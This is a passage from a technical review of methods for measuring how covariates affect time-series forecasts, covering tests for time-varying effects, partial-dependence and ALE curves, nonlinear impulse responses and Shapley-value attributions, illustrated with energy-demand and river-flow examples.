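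A simpler "seesaw" test alternates between the highest and lowest spending levels. It also separated the models within a few periods, but it may work less well when carryover is strong, because the stock averages out the swings. The revised version of the paper, *Identification of Nonlinear and Time-varying Effects in Marketing Mix Models* (Dew, Padilla and Shchetkina, 2025), still finds that one or two periods of the maximal separation test can be enough to tell the models apart. Both tests assume that one of the two models is right. If an effect is both curved and changing, the winning model may only be the better approximation.

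Varying the input is not enough to tell a changing effect from a fixed curve if the experimenter tries each level at only one time. *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments* (Heusch, 2026) simulates four experiments in which a retailer stops one type of advertising in some regions and continues it in others. Average weekly spending in the regions that continued ranged from €54,000 to €129,000 across the experiments. Together, they recovered the true response curve over the range of spending they covered.

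The method assumes the curve stayed the same throughout. The only high-spending experiment ran in weeks 55 to 58, so a low return in those weeks could reflect either diminishing returns or a temporary fall in effectiveness. The first and last experiments offer a partial check because they took place 120 weeks apart at similar spending, €54,000 and €57,000 a week. If their returns clearly differed, the assumption would be in doubt. Heusch leaves time-varying effects to future work.

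### Statistical tests for a changing curve

Analysts can't control many covariates, such as outdoor temperature, so they have to rely on past data. Econometricians have long tested whether the parameters of a regression stay constant. Most of these tests are designed to detect sudden breaks. *Testing for Smooth Structural Changes in Time Series Models via Nonparametric Regression* (Chen and Hong, 2012) extends them to gradual change by comparing the fitted values of a constant-parameter model with those of a model whose parameters vary smoothly.

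If the constant model is a straight line, a test of this kind can wrongly indicate a change over time when the effect is a fixed curve. In the opening example, it would compare a constant coefficient with one that rises from 1 to 4, and the rising one fits better even if the true relationship is x². To avoid this error, a test has to allow a curve of any shape and check only whether that shape changes.

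Vogt (2015), in *Testing for Structural Change in Time-Varying Nonparametric Regression Models*, develops such a test. It first estimates m(u, x), the expected response to input x at time u, by averaging observations with similar times and inputs. It then compares the estimated curves at every pair of times u and v. Apart from a scaling factor, the test statistic is

S = ∫∫ { ∫ [m̂(u, x) − m̂(v, x)]²·π(x) dx } du dv

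where π(x) is a weight that restricts the comparison to a chosen range of inputs. Noise makes S positive even when the curve is fixed. To find out how large S would be from noise alone, Vogt generates many artificial datasets from the time-averaged curve, adding randomly rescaled residuals, and recomputes S for each one.

In simulations with 1,000 observations and a wave-shaped curve, the test wrongly found a change in 7% of samples, close to the intended 5%. When the height of the wave rose from about 1.7 to 2.3, the test detected the change in 90% of samples. When it rose from about 1.85 to 2.15, the test detected the change in only 34%. So if the test finds no change, that is weak evidence that the curve is constant.

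Vogt also applied the test to the S&P 500 share index, using the previous day's volatility to predict today's. The curve did not differ significantly between a period after the technology bubble burst in 2000 and one at the start of the financial crisis in 2007. Over the last six months of 2008, which included the collapse of Lehman Brothers, most versions of the test rejected an unchanging curve.

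A rejection does not show which feature of the curve changed. The whole curve may have moved up or down, which would leave the effect of x the same. Vogt's analysis of the share index therefore first subtracts an estimate of the changing average. Other researchers study sudden changes. *Consistent nonparametric change point detection combining CUSUM and marked empirical processes* (2019) develops a test for a break in a curve of unknown shape, and Mohr and Selk (2019), in *Estimating change points in nonparametric time series regression models*, estimate when such a break occurred.

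Zhang and Wu's (2015) method chooses among a plain linear model, a fixed curve, a linear model with time-varying coefficients, and a curve that changes over time. It scores each model by combining its squared error with a penalty for complexity, then selects the model with the lowest score. In simulations with little noise, it never selected the fixed curve for data from a time-varying linear model, or the reverse. With 250 observations, it chose correctly in 88% of samples from a fixed curve and 98% of those from a time-varying linear model. With 1,000 observations, it was right more than 99% of the time in both cases.

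These results look much better than those of Dew and colleagues, but the task was easier. The series were longer, and the effects varied a lot, with the time-varying coefficient going from 4 to −4 and back. The input also kept returning to the same values throughout each series. The theory behind this method and Vogt's test requires such overlap, meaning that every input value within the range being studied must be possible at every time. The opening example, in which each value occurs once, does not meet this requirement, and more weeks of steadily rising input would not help.

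Zhang and Wu also applied their method to daily changes in US Treasury yields from 1990 to 2010, using the current yield as the input. It selected a time-varying linear model for six-month yields and a plain linear model for two-year yields. For the six-month series, the time-varying model scored −6.831, against −6.820 for the plain linear model and −6.814 for the fixed curve. It is also doubtful that this series meets the overlap requirement, because six-month yields were near 8% in 1990 and near 0.2% in 2010.

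## How can the effect be measured by changing the model's inputs?

Historical data contain only one temperature and one level of demand for each hour. With a trained forecaster, an analyst can enter a different temperature for the same hour and compare the two forecasts. This shows how the model responds in that hour, although the data cannot show whether the response is right. The comparison would give different results for the curve and the changing coefficient from the previous section, and each result would correctly describe its own model.

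### A slope for every time point

The local slope ∂ŷ(t+h)/∂x, computed at every time point, forms a path through the year.

For a neural network, standard software computes the slopes with the chain rule, working back from the output through each layer to the inputs. One backward pass gives the slopes for all inputs and takes about as much computation as a few forecasts. The analyst repeats it for each time point and horizon they want to study. If the model rescales each window, the calculation has to include that step, or the slopes will be in rescaled units.

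Wildi and Hadji Misheva (2022), in *A Time Series Approach to Explainability for Neural Nets*, add an intercept to these slopes. If w_i(t) is the slope for input i, the intercept is

b(t) = ŷ(t) − Σ w_i(t)·x_i(t)

The forecast then equals b(t) + Σ w_i(t)·x_i(t) exactly, and the table looks like the output of a regression with time-varying coefficients. For working days in the demand example, the intercept and temperature slope are 46 and −0.4 at 5 °C, 40 and 0 at 18 °C, and 26.8 and +0.6 at 30 °C. Each pair reproduces the forecast at its own temperature but may be wrong at others. For example, the pair for 5 °C would give a demand of 34 at 30 °C, where the model predicts 44.8.

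Wildi and Hadji Misheva use slopes because a network's weights are hard to interpret. They fitted a one-neuron network to the relation y = x plus noise three times, varying the random starting values or the fitting algorithm. The weight on x was 5.65, −4.16 and 1.72, although the squared errors were almost identical.

They then trained 100 networks to predict Bitcoin's next daily return from its last six. These inputs are past values of the target, but the calculation is the same for a covariate. The average slope for each input stayed close to 0.065 from 2018 to mid-2021, so the networks, despite having 801 parameters each, had learned to do little more than multiply the recent average return by a constant. The slopes varied more across networks than their average varied over time, which is a reason to compute the slopes over time for several copies of a model trained from different starting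 values.

The small movements in the average slope may still carry information. On days when the slope for the oldest return was unusually low, the next day's return averaged −0.51%, compared with +0.14% over the whole period. The next day's return was positive almost as often (51.1% of the time, compared with 52.2%), so the difference came from the size of the gains and losses.

When Wildi and Hadji Misheva trained networks on the level of the S&P 500 instead of its returns, the slopes drifted over time. They distrust this result because a strong trend can push neurons towards the limits of their output range, where the slope shrinks. A drifting slope can therefore be a side effect of the network's design.

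A random forest's forecast changes only in jumps as temperature varies, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, no matter how strongly temperature affects the forecast. The slope therefore can't be used to measure the effect.

### Changes of a realistic size

A what-if response works for any model, including one that a company offers only as an online service. If o(t) stands for all the other inputs and d for the chosen change, the response is

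Δ(t) = ŷ(x(t) + d, o(t)) − ŷ(x(t), o(t))

Measuring the effect by changing an input takes two runs of the model per time point. Near a threshold, the measured effect can differ greatly from the slope. On a working day, for example, the slope is zero just below the threshold of 22 °C and 0.6 units of demand per °C just above it. A rise of 5 °C adds 3.0 units of demand when it starts from 22 °C. The same rise adds 2.4 units when it starts from 21 °C, even though the slope there is zero.

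Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend replacing derivatives with such differences, which they do not divide by the step size. Dividing 2.4 by five would suggest 0.48 units per degree, but the model's prediction does not change at that rate at any temperature between 21 °C and 26 °C.

A single difference does not show how the prediction changes between the two inputs. Raising the temperature from 12 °C to 30 °C on a working day raises predicted demand from 41.2 to 44.8. A straight line between these points passes through 43.2 at 22 °C, but the model predicts 40 there. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore report a non-linearity measure with each difference, based on how closely the model follows the straight line. *fmeffects* (2023) describes an R package that computes both.

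The method also allows several inputs to change together. Suppose a planner replaces a working day at 30 °C with a weekend day at 35 °C. The extra heat alone would raise the model's demand forecast by 3.0 units, and the weekend alone would lower it by 2.4. Making both changes lowers the forecast by 0.9, rather than raising it by 0.6 as the sum of the separate effects would, because heat adds less demand at weekends. For a holiday marker, the change is a switch from off to on.

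The measured effect can depend on the step size. In a random forest, changing the temperature by 0.1 °C usually leaves the forecast unchanged but occasionally makes it jump. In any model, a very small step makes rounding errors matter, and a very large step can take the model beyond the conditions in its training data.

The analyst also has to decide which time steps to change. Raising the temperature only at noon, raising it all day, and raising it on the previous day too are different experiments. Hertel and colleagues found that on cold days their models responded mainly to the difference in temperature from 24 hours earlier. If a model depended only on that difference, raising the temperature by 5 °C on both days would not change its forecast.

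### Curves for separate periods

Repeating the what-if calculation over a grid of temperatures gives an individual curve, which shows the forecast for one time point at every temperature on the grid. With K grid values, this takes K runs. Averaging the individual curves over the n time points in a period P gives a partial-dependence curve:

PD_P(x) = (1/n)·Σ ŷ(x, o(t)), summed over t in P

Separate curves for different periods, such as January and July, can show why the model's slope changes. In the demand example, the January and July curves for working days are identical, and the slope differs between a cold January (−0.4) and a hot July (+0.6) only because the temperature has changed. In the model f = (b₀ + b₁·t)·x from the second section, the curve itself changes, from a straight line with a slope of −0.4 in the first year to one with a slope of −0.5 five years later.

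Differences between the curves can also come from the mix of days in each period. Over ordinary weeks, with five working days and two weekend days, the partial-dependence curve rises by 0.51 units per degree above 22 °C. This is an average over working days and weekend days, and no single day has that slope. In a fortnight when every day counts as a weekend, the curve rises by only 0.3 units per degree.

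A partial-dependence curve for January also includes forecasts for 30 °C in January, a combination the model has never met. Accumulated-local-effect (ALE) curves avoid most such combinations. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, computes them as follows:

1. Divide the observed values of x into K intervals, usually with equal numbers of observations.
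2. For each time point, run the model with x at the lower and upper ends of its interval, keep the other inputs at their actual values, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains x, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

Before the final shift, the formula is

ALE(x) = Σ_k (1/n_k)·Σ_t [ŷ(z_k, o(t)) − ŷ(z_{k−1}, o(t))]

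where the first sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing x, the second runs over the n_k time points in interval k, and z_{k−1} and z_k are the ends of that interval.

Raising the temperature from 22 °C to 26 °C increases the model's forecast by 2.4 units on a working day and 1.2 on a weekend day. If all the days in that interval were working days, the ALE curve would rise by 2.4 across it. The partial-dependence curve would rise by 2.06, because it averages over every day in the period, including the cool weekends.

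A plot of the average forecast at each temperature also avoids unusual combinations, but it mixes the effects of different inputs. Cold hours are often dark, so the plot would include lighting demand in the effect of temperature. Each difference used in an ALE curve is between two forecasts with the same daylight, so lighting demand cancels out unless it interacts with temperature.

Apley compared ALE and partial-dependence curves in a simulation where two inputs were almost equal and the target was x₁ + x₂² plus noise. He generated 50 datasets and fitted a neural network to each. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial-dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

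ALE curves also require fewer model runs than partial dependence, 2n instead of K·n. For a year of hourly forecasts and 50 grid values, that is 17,520 runs instead of 438,000. However, ALE curves are hard to compare between periods because each covers only the temperatures that occurred in its period. The January and July curves may hardly overlap, and because each has its own mean of zero, only their slopes and shapes are comparable.

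García-García and colleagues cite a 2023 study of volatility forecasting in which Christensen and co-authors used ALE curves to show how machine-learning forecasts responded to past volatility and economic covariates.

### Averages that hide the effect

An average effect, even when carefully computed, may not match the effect on any actual day. In the first section, the slopes of −0.4, 0 and +0.6 had a mean of 0.07. A planner who relied on that mean would get the direction of the effect wrong on cold days.

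Opposite effects can also cancel out across a whole curve. Apley considers the model f = x₁·x₂, where both inputs have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The slope for x₁ is x₂, which is positive half the time and negative the other half, so the partial-dependence curve for x₁ is flat. If the inputs have correlation ρ, the ALE curve is ρ·(x₁² − 1), which is also flat when ρ = 0. If x₂ follows the seasons, x₁ can have a strong effect all year and still appear irrelevant in both annual curves. Plotting the individual curves or separating the seasons would reveal the effect.

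Scholbeck and colleagues argue against a single average for this reason. They compute the what-if response for every observation, fit a regression tree that groups observations with similar responses, and report an average for each group. For small temperature changes in the demand example, an ideal tree would split at 15 °C and 22 °C, and then split the hot days into working days and weekends. The average would be −0.4 below 15 °C, 0 between 15 °C and 22 °C, +0.6 on hot working days and +0.3 on hot weekends.

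Calendar months make poorer groups in this example because a single April can contain both heating and cooling days. But adding the date to the tree's inputs can show whether the model's response has changed in a way that weather and day type don't explain. It has if the tree still splits by year among days that are similar in both.

### Responses that spread over the horizon

Changing an input in one hour can affect many later forecasts. If the model predicts all H steps at once, the analyst can measure the whole response with two runs, one with the change and one without it. If the model predicts one step at a time, the analyst also has to feed each forecast back in as the latest past value, in both runs, until the end of the horizon.

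Economists call such a response over time an impulse response, and the change that starts it a shock. In a linear model, the response is proportional to the shock and the same for every history. For nonlinear models, Koop, Pesaran and Potter (1996), in *Impulse response analysis in nonlinear multivariate models*, introduced the generalised impulse response. Van Dijk, Franses and Boswijk (2000), in *Asymmetric and Common Absorption of Shocks in Nonlinear Autoregressive Models*, state it as

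GI(h, v, history) = E[y(t+h) | shock v at time t, history] − E[y(t+h) | history]

Both terms average over everything that could happen between t and t+h, and the second also averages over the shocks that could have occurred at time t. A forecaster who changes a known-future covariate usually uses one planned value as the baseline instead of an average, and *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the choice of this baseline can matter in a nonlinear model.

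The river model from the second section shows why the averaging matters. In that model, each millimetre of rain adds 0.2 to the flow if the previous day's flow was 10 or less, and 0.8 if it was higher. Half of each day's flow carries over to the next. Suppose Sunday's flow was 10 and the planned rainfall is 20 mm on Monday and 10 mm on Wednesday. Tuesday is equally likely to bring no rain or 26 mm.

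If an extra 5 mm of rain falls on Monday and Tuesday is dry, Wednesday's flow rises by 0.25. If Tuesday is rainy, the extra water pushes Tuesday's flow just past 10, and Wednesday's flow rises by 6.25. The average of the two responses is 3.25. An analyst who replaced Tuesday's rain with its mean of 13 mm would get 0.25 and miss the risk of the larger rise.

| Sunday's flow | Change in Monday's rain | Effect on Monday's flow | Average effect on Wednesday's flow |
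|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5 mm | +1 | +3.25 |
| 10 | +10 mm | +2 | +7.4 |
| 10 | −5 mm | −1 | −0.25 |
| 14 | +5 mm | +4 | +1 |

Doubling the extra rain more than doubles Wednesday's response, and reducing the rain has a much smaller effect than increasing it. Van Dijk and colleagues describe measuring this asymmetry by adding the response to a shock and the response to its opposite. The sum is zero in a linear model and 3.0 here for a 5 mm change. The effect of the extra rain also depends on earlier rain. After a wet Sunday, it is larger on Monday but smaller on Wednesday, because the ground stays wet with or without the extra rain.

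*Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models* (2025) keeps the future shocks in the definition instead of averaging over them. In the river example, this would give two responses, 0.25 and 6.25, which a flood planner may find more useful than the average.

In *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions*, Potter (1998) explains why a derivative is a poor substitute at longer horizons. Infinitely small shocks are atypical in data recorded at fixed intervals, and users often care about large ones. The derivative also need not approach zero as the horizon grows, even when the starting point eventually stops affecting the process.

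For most nonlinear models there is no formula for the two averages, so researchers simulate them. *More Potent Monetary Policy?* (2007), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, sets out the steps for a model with a threshold:

1. Choose a date and take the actual past values at that date as the history.
2. Draw a sequence of future shocks at random from the model's past errors, and simulate the series.
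3. Simulate it again with the same draws, adding the chosen shock to one variable at the start.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 1,000 times and average the differences.
5. Repeat for every date in the regime of interest, and average again.

With 100 histories and a horizon of 12 steps, this takes 2.4 million one-step forecasts for each shock size. That is easy for a small threshold model but takes a lot of compute for a large neural network. Skipping the final average over histories keeps a separate response for each date, which shows how the effect changes over time.

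The simulation is unnecessary for a model trained to minimise squared error over the whole horizon. Such a model is trained to predict the mean of y(t+h) directly, so the difference between two of its forecasts estimates the difference between two averages. This doesn't hold for a model that reports medians. In the river example, if the probability of rain on Tuesday were 40% instead of 50%, a median forecast might not reflect the rain at all.

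### Which other variables may react

Every response over time depends on which inputs the analyst allows to change. Suppose a model of grid demand also includes sunshine, and a 5 °C rise from 22 °C on a working day usually comes with extra sunshine, which lowers demand by 1 unit by raising rooftop solar output. The forecast rises by 3.0 units if the analyst holds sunshine fixed, but by 2.0 if sunshine changes as it usually does.

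Holding the other inputs fixed suits an analyst who wants to check what the model has learned about temperature. A planner preparing for a heatwave would usually want the other weather variables to change too. A forecasting model that takes future covariates as given does not adjust them, so the user has to supply a consistent set of values or predict them with a second model.

The result also depends on whether the target's own past values stay fixed or respond to the change. In the first section's ARX model, a lasting one-degree increase lowers the forecast by 0.4 at every step if the previous value of y stays fixed, and eventually by 0.8 if y responds. Derivatives and what-if changes at a single step give the first number, while an impulse response gives the second.

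Models that predict several variables together let all of them react after the first step, but the analyst still has to decide what happens at the moment of the shock. The Reserve Bank procedure adds the shock to one variable and leaves the other shocks at their random values. These values also affect the response in models where simultaneous shocks interact. *A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis* (2026) presents one such model, in which the response also depends on the history and the size of the shock.

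### An LSTM of the US economy

In *Shock Propagation in LSTM Multivariate Time Series Systems*, Chan-Lau and Quach (2025) apply the idea to an LSTM, a type of neural network. They trained it on six quarterly US series from 1985 onwards: real GDP, unemployment, wages, import prices, consumer prices and the money supply. They converted all six to year-on-year growth rates and put them on a common scale. The LSTM predicts the next quarter from the previous eight.

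Their "LSTM multiplier" is the difference between two forecasts:

multiplier(s) = ŷ(t+s) with the shock − ŷ(t+s) without it

To measure the effect, Chan-Lau and Quach add one standard deviation to the current value of one series, predict the next quarter, feed the prediction back in and continue for 12 quarters. They then repeat the forecast without the shock and subtract it from the shocked forecast. Doing this from each historical starting point gives a range of responses, which they report as a median and an interquartile range.

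The 12-quarter multipliers for a GDP shock varied considerably with the starting conditions. In the median response, the effect on the real economy faded by the end of the sixth quarter. Import and consumer prices rose, and unemployment fell.

The researchers compared these results with a vector autoregression (VAR), a linear model that predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. They report that most responses were similar, but describe the comparison only in words. Two responses to the GDP shock differed. The money supply fell in the LSTM but typically rises in a VAR, and wages fell before rising, while the VAR predicted a rise. To explain these differences, Chan-Lau and Quach suggest that central banks may tighten policy in an expansion and that more people may enter the workforce. These explanations are plausible, but the study does not test them against the possibility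 that the network learned the wrong response.

They also argue that the LSTM's responses could be more accurate than the VAR's because its forecasts are. For 2015–2019, the LSTM's quarterly errors were lower than the VAR's for five of the six series. From 2020 to 2024 they were lower for all six, and for unemployment the LSTM's error was 2.14 while the VAR's was 5.37. On a second dataset of monthly series, however, the VAR had lower errors for four of six series over the full test period. These errors are all for one-step-ahead forecasts, so they are little evidence of how accurate a response is 12 quarters later.

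The multiplier also differs from a generalised impulse response because it follows a single path of point forecasts and does not average over future shocks. The river example shows that the two can differ widely near a threshold. The shock of one standard deviation is also large, because year-on-year GDP growth usually changes gradually from quarter to quarter. A jump of that size in a single quarter, with the other five series unchanged, would be unusual.

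Chan-Lau and Quach say their method has the advantage of needing no assumptions about which variable affects which, and they acknowledge that it therefore ignores economic causality. The multipliers come from one trained network for each dataset. The slopes varied a lot among Wildi and Hadji Misheva's 100 networks, so retraining the LSTM from other starting values would be a useful check on the unexpected responses of wages and the money supply.

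## How can each forecast be divided among its inputs?

To explain why yesterday's forecast was 44.8 units when the usual figure is 40, an analyst has to divide the extra 4.8 units among the inputs. If the inputs interact, separate what-if responses are not enough, because they may not add up to 4.8.

### The Shapley value

In the demand example, the forecast is 44.8 for a working day at 30 °C and 40 for a weekend day at 18 °C. Raising only the temperature of the weekend day to 30 °C gives 42.4. Changing only the weekend day to a working day leaves the forecast at 40, because the example has no heating or cooling at 18 °C. So heat alone accounts for 2.4 of the 4.8-unit difference, and the other 2.4 appear only when a hot day is also a working day.

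The Shapley value splits such a joint part equally, so temperature gets 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6 and the working day gets 1.2. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game.

The equal split follows from four requirements, which Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) list in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. The contributions must add up to the whole difference. Interchangeable inputs must get equal contributions, and an input that never changes the forecast must get zero. If a forecast is the sum of two others, its contributions must be the sums of theirs.

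Any forecast is a sum of parts, each of which appears only when a certain group of inputs is present, such as the 2.4 units that require both heat and a working day. Inputs outside a part's group must get none of it, and those inside must share it equally because they are interchangeable. Adding up each input's shares therefore gives the only possible division of the forecast.

Averaging over orders gives the same result. If temperature changes first, it adds 2.4. If it changes after the day type, it adds 4.8. The average is 3.6. For n inputs, the contribution of input i is

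φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ]·[ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all groups of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the forecast when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Most software for this calculation goes by the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

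### The baseline moves the path

The same hot working day can also be compared with a weekend day at 5 °C, when the forecast is 44. Changing the temperature first lowers the forecast by 1.6, and changing it second raises the forecast by 0.8. Temperature therefore contributes −0.4, while the working day still contributes 1.2. The table gives the temperature contribution on five working days relative to each baseline.

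| Temperature | Forecast | Local slope, per °C | Contribution against an 18 °C weekend day | Contribution against a 5 °C weekend day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 44.0 | −0.4 | +4.0 | 0 |
| 12 °C | 41.2 | −0.4 | +1.2 | −2.8 |
| 18 °C | 40.0 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 26 °C | 42.4 | +0.6 | +1.8 | −2.2 |
| 30 °C | 44.8 | +0.6 | +3.6 | −0.4 |

Choosing the colder baseline lowers the whole path by 4 units, so a plot over the year would show temperature raising demand with one baseline and lowering it with the other. Changing the baseline's day type also changes the shape of the path. With an 18 °C working day as the baseline, temperature contributes 4.8 instead of 3.6 at 30 °C, but its contribution at 5 °C remains 4.0.

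At 30 °C, the contribution against the cold baseline and the slope have opposite signs, because only the contribution depends on the distance from the baseline. The difference is easiest to see in a linear model with average past conditions as its baseline. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the contribution in that case as

φ_i = β_i·(x_i − μ_i)

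where β_i is the coefficient and μ_i is the mean of the input. With a coefficient of −0.4 and a mean of 10 °C, temperature contributes +4 at 0 °C and −4 at 20 °C. These contributions rise and fall with the seasons, although the effect of a degree never changes. If the analyst later refreshes the baseline data and the mean rises to 12 °C, every contribution goes up by 0.8.

Someone looking for a real change in the effect should therefore keep the baseline fixed and plot the contributions against temperature instead of date. The points for two years will then fall on the same curve unless something other than temperature has changed.

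Some inputs have no natural baseline. Hertel and colleagues point out that if the baseline is a non-holiday, the holiday marker contributes nothing on non-holidays. For the day of the week, every sequence of days is equally common, and a baseline of seven consecutive Mondays is impossible. A common solution is to use many baselines. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that this is the same as computing the Shapley values for each baseline and averaging them. Averaging over the two baselines in the table would give temperature a contribution of 1.6 at 30 °C, measured from an average forecast of 42.

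### Marginal or conditional values

An analyst who averages over past data has to decide which data can stand in for an absent input. Let x_S be the actual values of the inputs in S. The two usual definitions are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) given X_S = x_S ]

The marginal version draws the absent inputs from all past data, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match x_S. The two versions give the same result if the inputs are independent, but weather and calendar variables rarely are.

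Suppose a forecaster returns the temperature, x₁, and ignores daylight, x₂. Both are measured in standard deviations from their means and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The marginal contributions are x₁ for temperature and 0 for daylight. In the conditional version, knowing only the daylight changes the expected forecast by ρ·x₂, because a bright day is probably warm, but it adds nothing once the temperature is known. Averaging these two effects gives daylight a contribution of ρ·x₂/2, which leaves x₁ − ρ·x₂/2 for temperature. With ρ = 0.9 and both inputs at 1, daylight gets 0.45 and temperature 0.55.

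*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the marginal version, on the grounds that dropping an input means intervening on what the model receives, so it should not change the analyst's beliefs about the other inputs. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) objects to methods that credit inputs the model never uses. It also notes that the different versions give very different results, which undermines the claim that the Shapley value is the unique fair answer. It proposes a method that uses a single explicit baseline and has its own uniqueness proof.

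On the other side, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating dependent inputs as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. The marginal version, like a partial-dependence curve, combines values that never occur together. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a person who has never married but is listed as a husband. Hertel and colleagues give a forecasting example in which Monday midnight is followed by Friday noon. A network can return almost anything for such inputs, and the marginal version averages these outputs into the explanation.

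Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the question. In one test, they trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and reset up to ten of them, in that order, to their averages. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. But their model is linear on the log-odds scale they used, so an input's marginal contribution is by definition the change from resetting it to its average.

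In their second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few inputs from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes the model had dropped.

The marginal version is better for showing how a forecaster uses temperature, provided the analyst avoids impossible combinations of inputs. Conditional contributions can change even when the model and the day's inputs stay the same. In the daylight example, if an analyst estimates the correlation separately for each season and it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the contribution of a daylight value of 1 falls from 0.45 to 0.15, even though the forecaster ignores daylight all year.

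Conditional values are also harder to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the analyst usually has to approximate an unknown distribution of the absent inputs for each group S. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise that changes the model's inputs directly, but only to plausible combinations. In a test like the daylight example, this method's values depended much less on the correlation than the conditional values did.

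### Crediting each lag and horizon

Time series have too many inputs to compute Shapley values exactly. One of the forecasters that Hertel and colleagues studied in 2025 receives a week of past values for seven series and a week of future values for six covariates, or 2,184 numbers. An exact calculation would need a forecast for each of the 2²¹⁸⁴ subsets of these inputs. An approximation that samples ten random orders of the inputs, uses each order forwards and backwards, and fills in missing inputs from 100 past examples still takes 4,368,000 model runs to explain one forecast.

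Grouping the inputs reduces the same procedure to 26,000 runs, with one group for each past day of load and one for each covariate. However, a group's contribution does not show which hours within it mattered.

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, avoid grouping. Their method treats each covariate at each time step as a separate input, called a cell, and computes a separate contribution to each step of the horizon. It also divides up a different quantity. Instead of the forecast, it uses the negative squared error:

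v_h(S) = −[ y(t+h) − ŷ_S(t+h) ]²

Here ŷ_S is the forecast when every cell outside S is set to its training mean. A positive contribution means the cell made the forecast more accurate.

Suppose the forecast for the hot working day is 44.8, the baseline forecast for a mild weekend day is 40, and actual demand is 46. Temperature then contributes +28.8 and the working day +5.76, in squared units. If actual demand is 39 instead, with the same forecast and inputs, the contributions are −21.6 and −11.04. They therefore explain past errors, and nobody can compute them for tomorrow's forecast until tomorrow's demand is known.

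To estimate the contributions, the method starts with every cell at its mean, restores the cells one at a time in random order, and records how much the error changes at each step. It then repeats this in the reverse order and averages the two results. For any two cells, each comes first in one of the two orders, so the method computes effects that involve only one or two cells exactly. A linear forecaster with squared error has no other effects, so one pair of orders is enough, but other models need more pairs. With 24 time steps and 14 variables there are 336 cells, and 32 pairs take about 21,600 model runs for each forecast.

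Zhao and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which one input mattered only at steps 8 to 11 of a 24-step window and another only at steps 16 to 19. The centres of the estimated profiles were 9.7 and 17.0, close to the true values of 9.5 and 17.5. In another test, an input's influence shrank by 15% with each step of the horizon, and the estimates followed this decline.

They then applied the method to weather, transformer-temperature and exchange-rate data, using an LSTM, a transformer and a linear model for each dataset. Most inputs had an almost uniform profile over the 24 past steps. No type of network consistently gave more weight to recent data than the other types did. For the exchange-rate transformer, the profile still varied noticeably between repeated runs of the estimator, so its details are unreliable.

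The published profiles average the absolute contributions over many forecast dates. They show how influence varies with lag and horizon, but not how it changes over calendar time or whether an input helped or harmed accuracy. The underlying results include a signed value for each date, so an analyst could plot those values instead.

### Redundant inputs

Forecasting models often receive the same information twice, for example from two nearby weather stations. The simplest way to measure an input's value is to remove it and see how much the error grows, but this can underestimate the value of both copies. Suppose a model averages two identical signals. The signals and the outcome are all 1, and a removed signal is replaced by a baseline of 0. The squared error is 0 with both copies, 0.25 with one and 1 with neither. Removing either copy alone adds only 0.25, so the two separate removals add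 a total of 0.5, half the error added by removing both together.

Shapley values average each copy's contribution over both orders in which the copies can be added. The copy added first reduces the error by 0.75 and the second by 0.25, so each is credited with 0.5, and together they account for the full reduction of 1.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network. They gave it two noisy copies of one signal and compared the accuracy lost from removing both copies with the credit each method assigned.

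| Correlation between the copies | Credit from TempShap | Credit from removing one cell at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied so much between runs that the two methods are indistinguishable. The Shapley credit for the pair also depends on how the inputs are grouped. When the researchers treated each variable's whole history as a single input, the pair received about 347% of its joint value. The contributions of all the inputs still added up to the correct total, as required, but that requirement doesn't apply to any particular pair.

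In a deletion test, the Shapley ranking did better than the one-at-a-time ranking in 26 of 27 runs when the researchers replaced the deleted cells with their mean values, but in only 11 when they used values predicted from the remaining cells. Its advantage therefore depends on how the test fills the deleted cells.

Redundancy also means that a variable's positive Shapley value is not enough to show that cancelling its paid data feed would make forecasts worse. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which one variable influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly influences the target. The first adds no information once the other two are available, but its Shapley value is positive because it helps when the others are absent.

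### Withholding inputs

All the methods so far have to make up values for absent inputs, but some forecasting models can run without those inputs. Hertel and colleagues built one for their 2025 study, a transformer called SHAPformer. Setting an input's attention score to minus infinity makes its attention weight zero, so nothing from that input reaches the forecast. During training, the researchers hid each covariate and each past day at random half the time, so the network learned to forecast from incomplete inputs.

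The researchers tested the explanations on 120,000 artificial two-week load series with known rules. Load depended on the hour, weekday, month and holidays, and another covariate scaled it up or down. Two more covariates were noise. To get the correct contributions, the researchers applied the Shapley calculation to the rules themselves, resampling the absent inputs 1,000 times and avoiding impossible combinations.

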